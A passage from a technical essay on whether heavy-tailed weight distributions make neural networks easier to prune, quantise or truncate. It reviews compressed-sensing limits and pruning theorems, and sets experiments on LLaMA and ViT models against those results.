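|---|---|---|---|
| Error when keeping 4 of 16 entries | 0% | 87% | 87% |
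| Error when keeping 1 of 4 singular values | 87% | 87% | 0% |
| Error when keeping 1 of 4 columns | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Stable rank | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The matrix 2I is sparse but has full rank, while J has rank 1 but no zeros. H looks incompressible by every measure in the table, but it is a *Hadamard matrix* that a simple rule can extend to any larger size that is a power of two. Each step arranges four copies of the current matrix in a square and reverses the signs in the bottom right copy. A one-line program can therefore produce the 1,024 × 1,024 version, which has more than a million entries and a stable rank of 1,024.

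Whether a network is compressible can also depend on the data. If every input in S is zero in its last three positions, keeping only the first column of 2I reproduces all the outputs exactly, even though the error in the weights is 87%.

The example also shows that a rotation can remove one kind of compressibility and leave another unchanged. Multiplying 2I by the rotation H/2 gives H, which has the same singular values and stable rank as 2I but no sparsity.

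### How a heavy tail can make compression harder

Quantisation stores each weight in a few bits by rounding it to one of a small number of levels. A uniform quantiser with n bits spaces 2ⁿ levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight, so the step between levels is

s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ⁿ − 1).

Suppose a row has 1,000 weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. With 4 bits, the step between rounding levels is 2/15, and the typical rounding error is about 7% of the typical weight. Adding one weight of 14 increases the step to 1, so the ordinary weights all round to −1, 0 or 1, and their typical error rises to 50%. The same outlier reduces the error from pruning. If only the largest weight is kept, the relative error is 79% with the outlier, compared with 99.9% without it.

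*ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) measured this waste in Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In a typical row, the largest 5% of weights by magnitude take up about half of the range. Halving the range would give the same step with one bit fewer, so these few weights add one bit to every weight in the row. When each weight has only two or three bits, that is a half or a third of the total.

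Even in a row of 4,096 Gaussian weights, the largest 5% take up about 46% of the range, so the figure alone does not show that the weights are heavy-tailed. With a power law of α = 3, they would take up about 83%, and the waste would be about 2.6 bits. Li and colleagues found that most layers look close to Gaussian, with extreme outliers mostly in the first few layers.

One remedy is to code the outliers separately. *ICQuant* splits each row into the largest 5% of weights and the rest, and gives each group its own quantiser with about half the range. The decoder then needs the outliers' positions, which Li and colleagues record by storing the gaps between neighbouring outliers. The average gap is 20, so six bits are usually enough for each, and the gaps add about 0.31 bits per weight. No code for randomly placed outliers could go below about 0.29. Marking every weight as ordinary or not would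 take a full bit per weight and cancel the saving, while storing a 16-bit position for each outlier would add 0.8 bits per weight. At roughly 3.3 bits per weight, the method cut the squared rounding error to about a quarter of that of ordinary rounding.

Another remedy is to rotate the weights and inputs together, which leaves the layer's output unchanged because Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx) for any rotation matrix R. *KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2025) describes how to merge many of these rotations into neighbouring layers, where they add no computation when the model runs. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix scaled so that each entry has size 1/√d, where d is the length of the row. An outlier of 64 in a row of 1,024 weights then contributes only ±2 to each rotated weight. Several outliers can still add up in the same position, as *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided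 Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) points out for inputs, so methods often flip signs at random before rotating.

Ryu and colleagues found that randomly rotating one attention matrix of Llama 3 8B reduced its largest weight from 44 standard deviations to 17. Nearly Gaussian weights have few extreme values for rotation to reduce, and Li and colleagues saw a substantial benefit only in the first block of layers.

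Rotation makes pruning harder for the same reason that it makes quantisation easier. In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed 40% of the weights of Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT. Perplexity rose from 6.1 to 8.5 without rotation and to 98.2 with it. They attribute part of the damage to a pruning method that isn't adapted to the rotation, so lost sparsity may not explain the whole increase. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) describes the same contrast without rotation, in a memory network whose weights form two clusters. The network tolerates quantisation well but magnitude pruning badly.

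Heavy tails make weights harder to compress when every weight gets a code of the same length. It is a classical result of information theory that, among numbers with the same variance, Gaussian ones need the most bits to reach a given squared error. Heavier-tailed numbers need fewer, provided that common values get short codes and rare ones get long codes. Ryu and colleagues compared such variable-length codes with fixed-length ones on simulated and real weights. The variable-length codes stayed close to the theoretical limit throughout, whereas the fixed-length codes moved further from it as the number of bits grew, especially for heavy tails.

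### What each measure needs before it gives a bound

A compression bound counts possible descriptions, so only some of these measures fit into one directly.

| Measure | What a bound still needs |
|---|---|
| Description length | The compressed network's training error, and a decoder fixed before training |
| (γ, S)-compressibility | The number of parameters in g and of values each can take |
| Kept fraction | The positions and precision of the remaining weights, and a threshold based on training data |
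| k-term, column or truncation error | A bit count, and a proof that the change in the weights barely changes the outputs |
| Stable rank | The largest singular value of each layer, and the lead of the correct class on the training data |

The proof about outputs is the hardest to supply. Suppose that each of a network's ten layers can stretch its input by a factor of 2. An error of 0.01 in the first layer's output could grow to 5.12 by the last layer, enough to change many predictions. Real networks may damp such errors, but one cannot tell whether they do from the size of the error in the weights.

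## When a heavy tail makes a matrix compressible

Premise 2 depends on a result that a heavy tail implies a small compression error. There is such a result in compressed sensing for independent draws, but only if their variance is infinite. Most trained layers do not appear to meet that condition. If the variance is finite, whether a heavy tail helps depends on the rest of the distribution.

### The limit for independent draws

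Draw N numbers independently from one distribution, keep the fraction κ with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. Let p(x) be the density of the absolute values, and let t be the threshold that a share κ of them exceeds. Gribonval and colleagues proved that the relative compression error, measured in the q-norm, approaches a fixed value as N grows:

(relative error)^q → G_q(κ) = ∫₀ᵗ x^q p(x) dx / ∫₀^∞ x^q p(x) dx.

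The numerator is the average contribution of the draws below the threshold, which pruning removes, and the denominator is the average contribution of all draws. Convergence happens with probability 1, so the formula describes practically every long list, not only the average one.

For q = 2, G₂ is the share of the squared norm that pruning removes, and the relative error is √G₂. Keeping 90% of the squared norm therefore leaves an error of √0.1, or about 32%, and reducing the error to 10% requires keeping 99%.

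If the average of |w|^q is infinite, the denominator is infinite while the numerator stays finite, so G_q(κ) = 0 for every κ above zero. When the variance is infinite, which for a power law means α ≤ 2, the relative error falls to zero as the list grows, whether one keeps the largest 10% of the numbers by magnitude or only the largest 0.1%.

Amini, Unser and Marvasti (2011), in *Compressibility of Deterministic and Random Infinite Sequences*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They count how many of the largest numbers it takes to make up a given share of the norm, and call a distribution compressible if that count becomes a negligible fraction of the list. They prove that a power law is compressible whenever q is above α, while distributions with exponential tails, such as the Gaussian and the Laplace, are not compressible for any q. Their results left some boundary cases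 open, including the Cauchy distribution (α = 1) with q = 1. Gribonval and colleagues' formula settles that case, because the average absolute value of a Cauchy draw is infinite.

Whether a matrix counts as compressible can depend on q. For a pure power law with α above q, the top fraction κ of entries by magnitude holds κ^(1−q/α) of the sum of |w|^q. With α = 1.5, the top tenth of a long list of entries holds nearly all of the sum of squares (q = 2) but only 46% of the sum of absolute values (q = 1). The figures below all use q = 2, which corresponds to the Frobenius norm.

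### Why a few draws dominate

The removed numbers all lie below t, which does not depend on N, so their squares add up to at most Nt². The squares of all the numbers add up to N times the sample average of w², and when the variance is infinite, that average grows without limit as N increases. The removed numbers' share of the total sum of squares is at most t² divided by this average, so it goes to zero. To make the argument rigorous, Gribonval and colleagues cap the large draws, apply the formula for finite moments to the capped list, and then raise the cap.

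In a million draws from a power law with α = 1.5 that starts at 1, the smallest 900,000 are below 4.6, and their squares add up to about 3.5 million. The largest draw is of the order of 10,000, so its square is of the order of 100 million. On average, the squared norm of all the draws is only about four times the largest square, compared with about 40,000 times for a million Gaussian draws.

A longer list of heavy-tailed values also contains larger peaks. Amini and colleagues illustrate this with draws from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, where the values that stand out among the first 100 look insignificant among the first 1,000. *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* (2023) relies on the same effect and adds heavy-tailed noise to SGD in networks with one hidden layer.

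### How much the largest weights hold

When the variance is finite, the limit depends on the whole distribution. For the Laplace distribution, Gribonval and colleagues derive the kept share of the squared norm as

κ · (1 + L + L²/2), with L = ln(1/κ).

For a pure power law that starts at 1, with α above 2, the formula gives

κ^((α−2)/α).

The table applies the theorem to several distributions. "Pure" means the power law covers the whole distribution, so no draw is smaller than 1. Student's t and the generalised Pareto distribution have the same tail index as the pure law with α = 3, but many of their draws lie near zero. The last column gives the fraction one must keep for a relative error of 10%.

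| Distribution | Share held by top 10% | By top 1% | By top 0.1% | κ needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 73% |
| Laplace | 60% | 16% | 3.2% | 65% |
| Pure power law, α = 3 | 46% | 22% | 10% | 97% |
| Student's t, α = 3 | 71% | 36% | 17% | 64% |
| Generalised Pareto, α = 3 | 85% | 52% | 27% | 48% |
| Pure power law, α = 2.1 | 90% | 80% | 72% | 81% |
| Any with infinite variance | 100% | 100% | 100% | any κ > 0 |

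The tail index alone does not determine compressibility. Three of these distributions have α = 3, yet their top tenth holds from 46% to 85% of the squared norm. The Laplace distribution has no power-law tail, but at κ = 10% its largest values hold more of the squared norm than those of the pure power law with α = 3. They hold less when κ is below about 2.7%, and less than a third as much at κ = 0.1%.

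Pruning benefits both from very large numbers, which hold much of the norm, and from very small ones, which add little error when removed. The pure power law has no very small numbers, so it compresses poorly when the allowed error is small. Even with α = 2.1, keeping the error to 10% requires 81% of the draws, compared with 73% for the Gaussian.

Gribonval and colleagues note that compressibility also depends on the mass near zero when a distribution has a finite variance but an infinite average of w⁴, which for a power law means 2 < α ≤ 4. They describe some of these distributions as compressible and others as essentially incompressible, and leave the precise dependence open.

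If the average of w⁴ is finite, there is a general limit on what pruning can achieve. It follows from an inequality that holds for any list of numbers, independent or not:

kept share ≤ √(κ · K), where K = average of w⁴ / (average of w²)².

K is the *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution. At κ = 0.1, the limit is 55% for the Gaussian and 77% for the Laplace, while the actual shares are 44% and 60%. Gribonval and colleagues refine this argument to show that the kept share is at most 2√κ − κ once κ is small enough. Weights drawn from a distribution with a finite fourth moment therefore lose most of their norm under extreme pruning, however heavy the tails look.

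Consequently, in compressed sensing, when the unknown numbers follow a Laplace distribution and there are fewer than 15% as many measurements as unknowns, ordinary least squares recovers the numbers more accurately than a sparse method that is given the positions of the largest entries. Least squares does this without making any use of sparsity. Gribonval and colleagues use this result to argue against the common belief that Laplace draws are a good model of sparse data.

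### How many weights the guarantee needs

The theorem describes a limit, and close to α = 2 the limit is very far away. To estimate the effect for a list of N draws, one can cut the power law off at N^(1/α), which is roughly the largest value the list will contain. For α different from 2, the removed share is then about

(κ^(−c) − 1) / (N^c − 1), with c = (2 − α)/α.

For α = 2 it is ln(1/κ)/ln N. The next table gives the share that the top tenth holds for a pure power law.

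| α | Limit for infinite N | One million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 100% | 83% |
| 1.95 | 100% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 99% |

In the limit of infinitely many draws, the share rises to 100% as α falls to 2 and stays there for every smaller α. With a million draws, it is only 83% at α = 2 and keeps rising as α falls further. Reaching a relative error of 10% at κ = 0.1 takes about 1.6 million draws from a pure power law with α = 1.5, and about 10³³ with α = 1.95.

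That second value is realistic. Barsbey and colleagues build their pruning theorems on this result, and they compare the weights of a convolutional layer, whose estimated α is about 1.95, with draws from a stable law of the same index. A stable law this close to the Gaussian is even less compressible than the pure power law, because nearly all of its draws fall in a centre that looks Gaussian. With the spread σ set to 1, the chance that a draw exceeds a large t is only about 0.05 · t^(−1.95). Among a million such draws, the top tenth holds roughly 55% of the squared norm. The theorem guarantees that this share reaches 100% in the limit, but a layer of practical size would be only slightly more compressible than a Gaussian one.

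### What happens when the weights are dependent

The result also holds for some sequences of dependent values, which matters because trained weights are not independent draws. Silva and Derpich (2015), in *On the Characterization of ℓp-Compressible Ergodic Sequences*, extended it to stationary ergodic sequences. Stationary means the statistics are the same everywhere along the sequence, and ergodic means averages over one long sequence match averages over the distribution. For these sequences too, compressibility depends only on whether the relevant moment is finite. *Compressibility Analysis of Asymptotically Mean Stationary Processes* extends the analysis to sequences that need not be stationary, as long as their long-run averages converge.

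Requiring ergodicity excludes some heavy-tailed matrices, such as a Gaussian matrix whose entries are all multiplied by the same heavy-tailed random factor. The factor cancels from the relative error, so the largest tenth of the entries by magnitude holds 44% of the squared norm, whatever the value of α.

Barsbey and colleagues used simulated 500 × 500 matrices to test how dependence between entries affects pruning. They chose 250 values of α between 1.75 and 2 and drew three matrices for each. One had independent entries, one had independent columns with dependent entries inside each column, and one had entries that were all dependent. They measured how many entries they could prune at a relative error of 10%. With independent entries, a heavier tail allowed more pruning. The advantage disappeared as the entries became dependent. That is expected, because the fully dependent matrices follow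 exactly the construction with a common random factor.

Their trained networks most closely resembled the independent case, which they take as support for treating trained weights as independent. The evidence is indirect, because weights could depend on each other in many ways without changing the distribution within a layer. Such dependence would not affect magnitude pruning error, which depends only on that distribution, but it could strongly affect the singular values.

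### The same calculation for spectra

Under singular value truncation, a matrix's compressibility depends on its spectrum. The eigenvalues λ add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the share of it that truncation keeps is the sum of the largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. An infinite mean among the eigenvalues is the counterpart of an infinite variance among the weights.

Eigenvalues repel each other, so they are not independent, but the threshold argument still works as long as their histogram settles into a fixed distribution as the matrix grows. If that distribution has an infinite mean, the removed share goes to zero. If the mean is finite, the integral formula still applies, provided a few outlying eigenvalues do not make up a fixed share of the total.

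For a spectrum with density proportional to λ^(−a) above some smallest eigenvalue, and a above 2, the largest fraction κ of the eigenvalues holds

κ^((a−2)/(a−1))

of the squared Frobenius norm. This is a direct calculation from the power law, not a published theorem about trained networks. The table gives the result for κ = 0.1, together with the corresponding figures for large random matrices, whose spectra follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

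| Spectrum | Share held by top 10% of eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Pure power law, a ≤ 2 | 100% in the limit |
| Pure power law, a = 2.1 | 81% |
| Pure power law, a = 2.5 | 46% |
| Pure power law, a = 3 | 32% |
| Pure power law, a = 4 | 22% |
| Pure power law, a = 6 | 16% |
| Random square matrix | 31% |
| Random matrix with four times as many rows as columns | 19% |

A pure power law with a = 3 is hardly more compressible than a square matrix of random numbers, and one with a = 4 is less compressible than the random matrix. The small values are again the reason. A random square matrix has many eigenvalues near zero, which truncation can remove with almost no error, while a pure power law has none.

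The theorem guarantees a vanishing error only when a ≤ 2, but under HT-SR an exponent below 2 is a sign of over-fitting. According to Martin and Hinrichs, the fitted exponent lies between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained modern networks, and they rarely find a value below 2 in the best openly available ones. The theorem therefore covers almost none of the layers that count as good under HT-SR, though it does cover the over-fitted ones.

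The two ranges meet only at a = 2, the value that HT-SR treats as ideal. With eigenvalue density λ^(−a), the mean becomes infinite at a = 2, and the mean is what matters for truncation. Martin and Hinrichs instead attribute the importance of this value to the variance becoming infinite below 2, but the variance is already infinite for a ≤ 3.

Even at exactly 2, the guarantee is of little practical use. Keeping the top fraction κ of N eigenvalues then removes about ln(1/κ)/ln N of the squared norm. In a layer with 4,000 eigenvalues, the top tenth would hold about 72% of the squared norm. For the top tenth to hold 99%, which gives a relative error of 10%, the layer would need about 10¹⁰⁰ eigenvalues.

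Applying the theorem to the individual weights instead is unlikely to avoid the problem. Martin and Hinrichs find that a Laplace distribution almost always fits the weights well and that they do not look like draws from a power law. Keeping only the largest tenth of Laplace weights preserves 60% of the squared norm and leaves a relative error of 64%, which does not shrink as the layer grows.

When the weights are independent, truncation and magnitude pruning can keep different shares of the squared norm. With α = 3 and κ = 0.1, magnitude pruning keeps 46% if the weights follow a pure power law, but truncation of a large square matrix keeps only 31%. Truncation keeps less because the bulk of the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the eigenvalues beyond it hold a vanishing share of the squared norm. The largest eigenvalues have a = 2.5, and truncation would also keep 46%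 if the whole spectrum followed a pure power law with that exponent.

### What real spectra change

A fitted a usually describes only the eigenvalues above a cut-off, and the rest of the spectrum can matter just as much. Suppose that the top fifth of the eigenvalues follow a power law, and that the others average a fifth of the value at which the tail begins. The top tenth of all the eigenvalues then holds more than the pure power law would suggest:

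| a | Pure power law | Power law in the top fifth only |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 46% | 63% |
| 3 | 32% | 51% |
| 4 | 22% | 41% |

If the smaller eigenvalues instead average half the value at which the tail begins, the share for a = 3 falls from 51% to 35%. Raising a from 2.5 to 4 changes the share only slightly more. Layers with the same exponent can therefore differ considerably in compressibility, and a layer with a larger exponent can be more compressible than one with a smaller exponent.

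Martin and Hinrichs note that a power law with a cut-off sometimes fits better than a pure one, because the matrix is finite. If the cut-off stays fixed as the matrix grows, the mean is finite whatever the value of a, and the kept share never reaches 100%. However, a few outlying eigenvalues can hold most of the squared norm even when the spectrum doesn't follow a power law.

Choosing a distribution by how well it fits can also mislead. Gribonval and colleagues compared several distributions with coefficients that describe natural images. In patches of 8 × 8 pixels, a distribution with all moments finite appeared to fit well. Its fit deteriorated quickly in larger patches, where distributions with infinite variance did better. The finite-moment distribution still matched the small coefficients at every patch size, which the researchers warn could be deceptive when predicting compressibility.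 The comparison is only illustrative, because they tuned the infinite-variance fits by hand and the coefficients are not independent.

For a trained matrix, one can compute the truncation error from the squares of the singular values, without this extrapolation. The exponent is useful mainly for predicting what happens in larger networks. The truncation error may well be large. In the example with a = 3 and a power law in the top fifth, keeping a tenth of the singular values leaves a relative error of 70%, and for a square matrix the two thin factors still take up 20% of the original storage. If a network keeps its accuracy after this truncation, the theorem does not explain why. The explanation would have to involve the layer's inputs and how later layers use its outputs.

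## Are heavy-tailed trained networks easier to prune?

Independent draws from a distribution with infinite variance compress well in the limit of many draws, but trained weights are not known to meet either condition. Barsbey and colleagues assume both, derive pruning guarantees from these assumptions, and then prune real networks to test whether heavier tails make pruning easier.

### The assumption and the theorems

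The assumption, called the *heavy-tailed mean-field limit*, concerns a network whose layers keep growing while SGD runs for longer and longer. In the limit, any fixed number of weights taken from each layer must be independent of one another, and weights from the same layer must follow the same power law, with a tail index α below 2. The index may differ between layers.

Under the assumption, compressing any sufficiently large network to a fraction κ above zero gives a relative error below ε, except with a small probability, where κ, ε and that probability are all chosen in advance. Barsbey and colleagues prove this for magnitude pruning (Theorem 2), singular value truncation (Theorem 3) and node pruning (Theorem 4), which removes the columns with the smallest norms. Some versions of these theorems need a further condition.

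| Method | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, layer by layer | None |
| Magnitude pruning, whole network at once | Every layer has the same weight distribution |
| Singular value truncation | The weights follow symmetric stable laws, and the layer is neither the first nor the last |
| Node pruning | The layer is not the first |

The condition on whole-network pruning matters because pruning could otherwise remove an entire layer. Suppose a network has two layers with equally many weights, and the weights in one layer are a hundredth the size of those in the other. Pruning half of all the weights could delete the whole layer with the smaller weights at a relative error of only 1%, and the network would output zero for every input.

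The theorems do not specify how large the network must be. They also do not show that a heavier tail allows more pruning at a given network size. Barsbey and colleagues only partly justify that claim and leave a fuller theory to future work.

### Does SGD satisfy the assumption?

Nobody has proved that SGD produces weights that become both heavy-tailed and independent as the network grows. Barsbey and colleagues cite a proof of a similar limit for SGD in networks with one hidden layer, but the limiting weights have finite variance and are independent only between columns. The theorems showing that SGD produces heavy tails apply to models of fixed size and do not establish independence.

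The two kinds of result are hard to combine. Proofs of independence usually work by letting the network grow while rescaling the learning rate. Training then approaches either a deterministic process or one driven by Gaussian noise. *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* points out that Gaussian noise does not generally produce heavy-tailed solutions in this setting.

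Barsbey and colleagues reply that full independence is unnecessary. Their proofs still work if the relevant sequence is stationary and ergodic with a heavy-tailed distribution. That sequence is the weight matrix's entries for magnitude pruning, its singular values for truncation, and its column norms for node pruning.

This helps most with magnitude pruning, whose error depends only on the histogram of the weights. For truncation, the weaker condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because once the singular values are known to have such a heavy-tailed histogram, a direct calculation shows that truncation works, without any theory of the weights. In all three cases, it still has to be proved that SGD produces the heavy tail.

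### The pruning experiments

Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four and six hidden layers of width 2,048, and a network with eight convolutional layers. The networks had about 9 to 27 million weights, and each architecture was trained on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD without momentum, batch sizes of 50 and 100, and many learning rates, each held constant during training. They did not use batch normalisation, dropout or an explicit penalty on the weights. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss below 0.00005.

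They then ran SGD for 1,000 more steps, averaged the weights over those steps, and estimated α for each layer. They averaged α over the layers to get one number per network, which they describe as a heuristic without a clear theoretical meaning. They pruned the networks without retraining them.

Networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size had lower estimates of α. At a relative compression error of 10%, layers with lower estimates could lose more of their weights. Networks with lower estimates also kept more of their test accuracy as pruning increased, under both magnitude pruning and singular value truncation. Removing whole 3 × 3 kernels from the convolutional networks gave a similar pattern.

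They describe node pruning in the fully connected networks as "underwhelming" and suggest that the layers may have been too narrow for the theorem to apply. A calculation supports this. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of independent draws from a stable law with α = 1.95, each column's squared norm is the sum of 2,048 squares, which evens out most of the differences between columns. Only about 3% of the columns have a squared norm more than twice the typical value, so removing the smallest columns removes a large part of the matrix's norm.

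The one convolutional layer whose weights they display has the same estimated α, so even infinite variance would make it only slightly more compressible than a Gaussian layer. A change in the shape of the distribution could also produce the observed link between α and pruning at a fixed error. Laplace weights have a finite variance, yet they give a lower estimate of α than Gaussian weights and allow more pruning at this error. In a set of layers ranging from Gaussian to Laplace, those with heavier estimated tails could therefore be pruned more, even though none had a power-law tail.

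The test accuracy results are more informative, because accuracy is not calculated from the histogram of the weights. However, the learning rate and batch size varied along with α, and they may also affect how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its weights. The experiments therefore show that some training settings produce networks that are easier to prune and have lower estimates of α, but not that heavier tails make the networks easier to prune.

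### Adding heavy-tailed noise on purpose

One way to avoid the unproved assumption is to change the training method so that it holds. Wan and colleagues do this for a network with n hidden units whose output is the average of the units' outputs. If θᵢ is the list of weights entering unit i and R is the loss, each step is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηn · ∂R/∂θᵢ + σ η^(1/α) Xᵢ,

where Xᵢ is fresh noise from a stable law with α between 1 and 2, and σ sets its strength. The theory uses the exact gradient, so all the randomness during training comes from the added noise.

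In the proof, training with a small enough η stays close to a continuous-time process. As n grows, the units in that process become independent, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Each unit's weights then have infinite variance because the added noise does. The compressed sensing theorem then implies that, for any κ, a wide enough network has a small relative error after node pruning. Wan and colleagues also prove that with Gaussian noise and a vanishing step size, the weights are not compressible in this sense.

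The theorem requires η to be at most n^(−α/2−1), which is about 0.00000003 for n = 10,000 and α = 1.75. It also requires smooth, bounded units. The experiments are less restrictive. They use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and also train the output layer. The next table gives the share of columns that could be removed while keeping 90% of the squared norm, which corresponds to a relative error of 32%. ECG5000 is a set of heartbeat recordings.

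| Data and hidden units | Removable, no added noise | Removable, α = 1.75 | Test accuracy after pruning, no added noise | Test accuracy after pruning, α = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000, 10,000 | 11% | 55% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 11% | 41% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 12% | 50% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The removable share rose steadily as α fell from 1.9 to 1.75, which suggests that the heaviness of the tail matters, not just the presence of noise. The share was still far from the limit, where any share below 100% can be removed. On ECG5000, increasing the width from 2,000 to 10,000 units raised the removable share only from 49% to 55%, and individual runs varied by about 20 percentage points.

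The accuracy columns compare networks that lost different shares of their weights. On CIFAR-10, training with noise lowered test accuracy from 56.7% to 51.6% before any pruning, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Wan and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every network, those trained with noise kept more of their original accuracy. The same was true of a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a network with four hidden layers on CIFAR-100.

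This is good evidence that heavy-tailed noise can make a network easier to prune, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers introduced the heavy tail themselves.

### Compressible networks with dependent weights

Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, relax the independence assumption instead. In their model, the weight from node j to node k in the next layer is

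W_jk = √λⱼ · V_jk.

The V_jk are independent and Gaussian, and λⱼ is a random variance shared by all the weights leaving node j. A node with a large λⱼ tends to have large outgoing weights, so these weights depend on each other. The λⱼ are independent across nodes, and their sum over a layer must converge to a finite value as the layer widens.

The effect of pruning depends on how that sum is divided among the nodes. If every node's share becomes negligible as the layer widens, the network behaves like one with independent Gaussian weights, and pruning a fixed fraction of its nodes changes the output substantially. If a few nodes account for nearly the whole sum however wide the layer is, pruning any fixed fraction of the nodes, starting with the smallest λⱼ, changes the output by an amount that goes to zero as the width grows.

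The tail of the weights does not determine which case applies. Lee and colleagues compare several models for a layer of p nodes, and four of these models appear below. The values of α follow from the distributions of λⱼ.

| Distribution of λⱼ | Tail of the weights at finite width | Compressible in the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse gamma, shape 2 and scale 2/p | Power law, α = 4 | No |
| 1 with probability 2/p, otherwise 0 | No power law | Yes |
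| Beta, with parameters 1/p and 1/2 | No power law | Yes |
| Horseshoe, the square of a scaled half-Cauchy variable | Power law, α = 1 | Yes |

In the model where λⱼ is either 1 or 0, a layer has two active nodes on average, however many nodes it has. Pruning the inactive nodes does not change the layer's output. This is consistent with the theorem for independent draws, which applies when the distribution stays fixed as the list grows. Here the distribution changes with the width, and the fraction of inactive nodes increases.

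Lee and colleagues' guarantee is useful because it concerns outputs, but it applies to random weights, such as those at the start of training. It does not show that SGD concentrates a trained layer on a few nodes.

### Methods that prune heavy-tailed layers less

Two recent methods prune heavy-tailed layers the least and work well, although one might expect those layers to be the best ones to prune most if heavy tails make pruning easier.

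Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) base *AlphaPruning* on HT-SR, in which a heavier spectral tail is a sign that a layer has learned more. They fit the spectral exponent a to each weight matrix of a language model and average it within each transformer block, a group of layers that repeats throughout the model. They then remove a share of each block's weights that increases linearly with the block's average a, scaled to reach a chosen share for the whole model.

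They tested this by removing 70% of the 7 billion weights in LLaMA-7B, a language model. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is 5.68 without pruning. Wanda is a pruning method that scores each weight by its size and the size of its inputs.

| Rule for choosing weights within a matrix | Same share from every block | Share set by a |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 48,419 | 231 |
| Wanda | 85.8 | 23.9 |
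| SparseGPT | 26.3 | 18.5 |

Much of the improvement comes simply from pruning different blocks by different amounts. OWL, a rival method that allocates pruning according to unusually large activations, reached a perplexity of 19.5 with SparseGPT. After light fine-tuning, the rule's advantage over pruning all blocks equally was small, with a perplexity of 10.95 compared with 11.21. The rule also largely spares the early blocks of LLaMA-7B, because they have the lowest exponents. Errors in these blocks pass through the most later layers, so their position could explain part of the benefit.

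These results are compatible with those of Barsbey and colleagues because the two groups measured different tails and made different comparisons. Barsbey and colleagues estimated the tail of the individual weights and compared whole networks trained with different settings. Lu and colleagues estimated the tail of the spectrum and compared blocks within a single trained model, where pruning one block less means pruning another more.

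A matrix with a heavy spectrum can even be unusually hard to prune. One example is the earlier matrix whose entries are all +0.1 or −0.1 and whose rows are copies of the first row or its negative. One singular value accounts for the entire squared norm, so truncation to rank 1 is exact. But all the entries have the same magnitude, so keeping any 10% of them keeps only 10% of the squared norm. With Gaussian entries, magnitude pruning that keeps 10% of the entries keeps 44% of the squared norm.

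Lu and colleagues found this reversal in LLaMA-7B. When they used low-rank approximation instead of removing single weights, it worked better to compress the heavy-tailed layers more. Their hypothesis, which fits the example, is that removing single weights disturbs the whole spectrum, including the large singular values that carry what the layer has learned, whereas low-rank approximation leaves those values intact.

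*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to image models. The method fits a Marchenko–Pastur curve to each layer's spectrum, allows more pruning where the curve fits well, and protects layers with heavy tails. Layers in the same network can differ greatly. In one matrix of the image classifier ViT-B/16, the random-like bulk contained 99.7% of the spectrum, while in another it contained 73% and the curve fitted poorly.

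Their main method, SER, prunes too many weights, then restores the most useful ones. The final version uses magnitude pruning at low pruning levels and SER at higher ones. The unpruned ViT-B/16 scores 85.11% on ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 classes. With short fine-tuning after each round of pruning, the pruned model reached the following accuracies.

| Share of weights removed | Magnitude pruning | Removing the random-like part directly | Magnitude pruning, then SER |
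|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16% | 85.14% | 85.17% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 78.01% |

The method clearly helps at high levels of pruning. It both protects heavy-tailed layers and restores weights, so we cannot tell from the table how much each contributes. Berlyand and colleagues also find that removing everything below the edge of the fitted curve is too crude for these models, and they do not claim that everything below the edge is noise.

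The theoretical model in *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) gives another reason why the parts of a network that have learned most might be the most fragile. It divides the learned function into many components, which are learned one after another. Compression disturbs the components already learned, so it damages a longer-trained model more. After training time t, the test loss falls as t^(−χ), while the loss added by a disturbance of fixed size changes as t^γ, and the two exponents have a fixed sum. If χ is 0.25 and γ is 0.75, doubling the training time lowers the test loss by 16% and raises the damage from compression by 68%. The model describes components of the function, not spectra of weight matrices, so it supports the general idea more than it supports any rule based on a.

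### Small error in the weights and small loss of function

The conflict also depends on equating changes in the weights with changes in performance. The theorems of Barsbey and colleagues limit the former, whereas allocation methods try to limit the latter. Suppose the harm from pruning a layer is the squared relative error in its weights multiplied by the layer's sensitivity. A layer with an error of 20% and a sensitivity of 100 contributes 4, while one with an error of 40% and a sensitivity of 10 contributes 1.6. It can therefore be right to prune the second layer harder even though its weights compress less well.

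Barsbey and colleagues do connect the two, by proving that a small enough error in the weights implies a small change in the output. The usual argument of this kind adds up the errors layer by layer. If each of L layers has a relative error of at most ε, the output changes by at most

‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · ((1 + ε)^L − 1),

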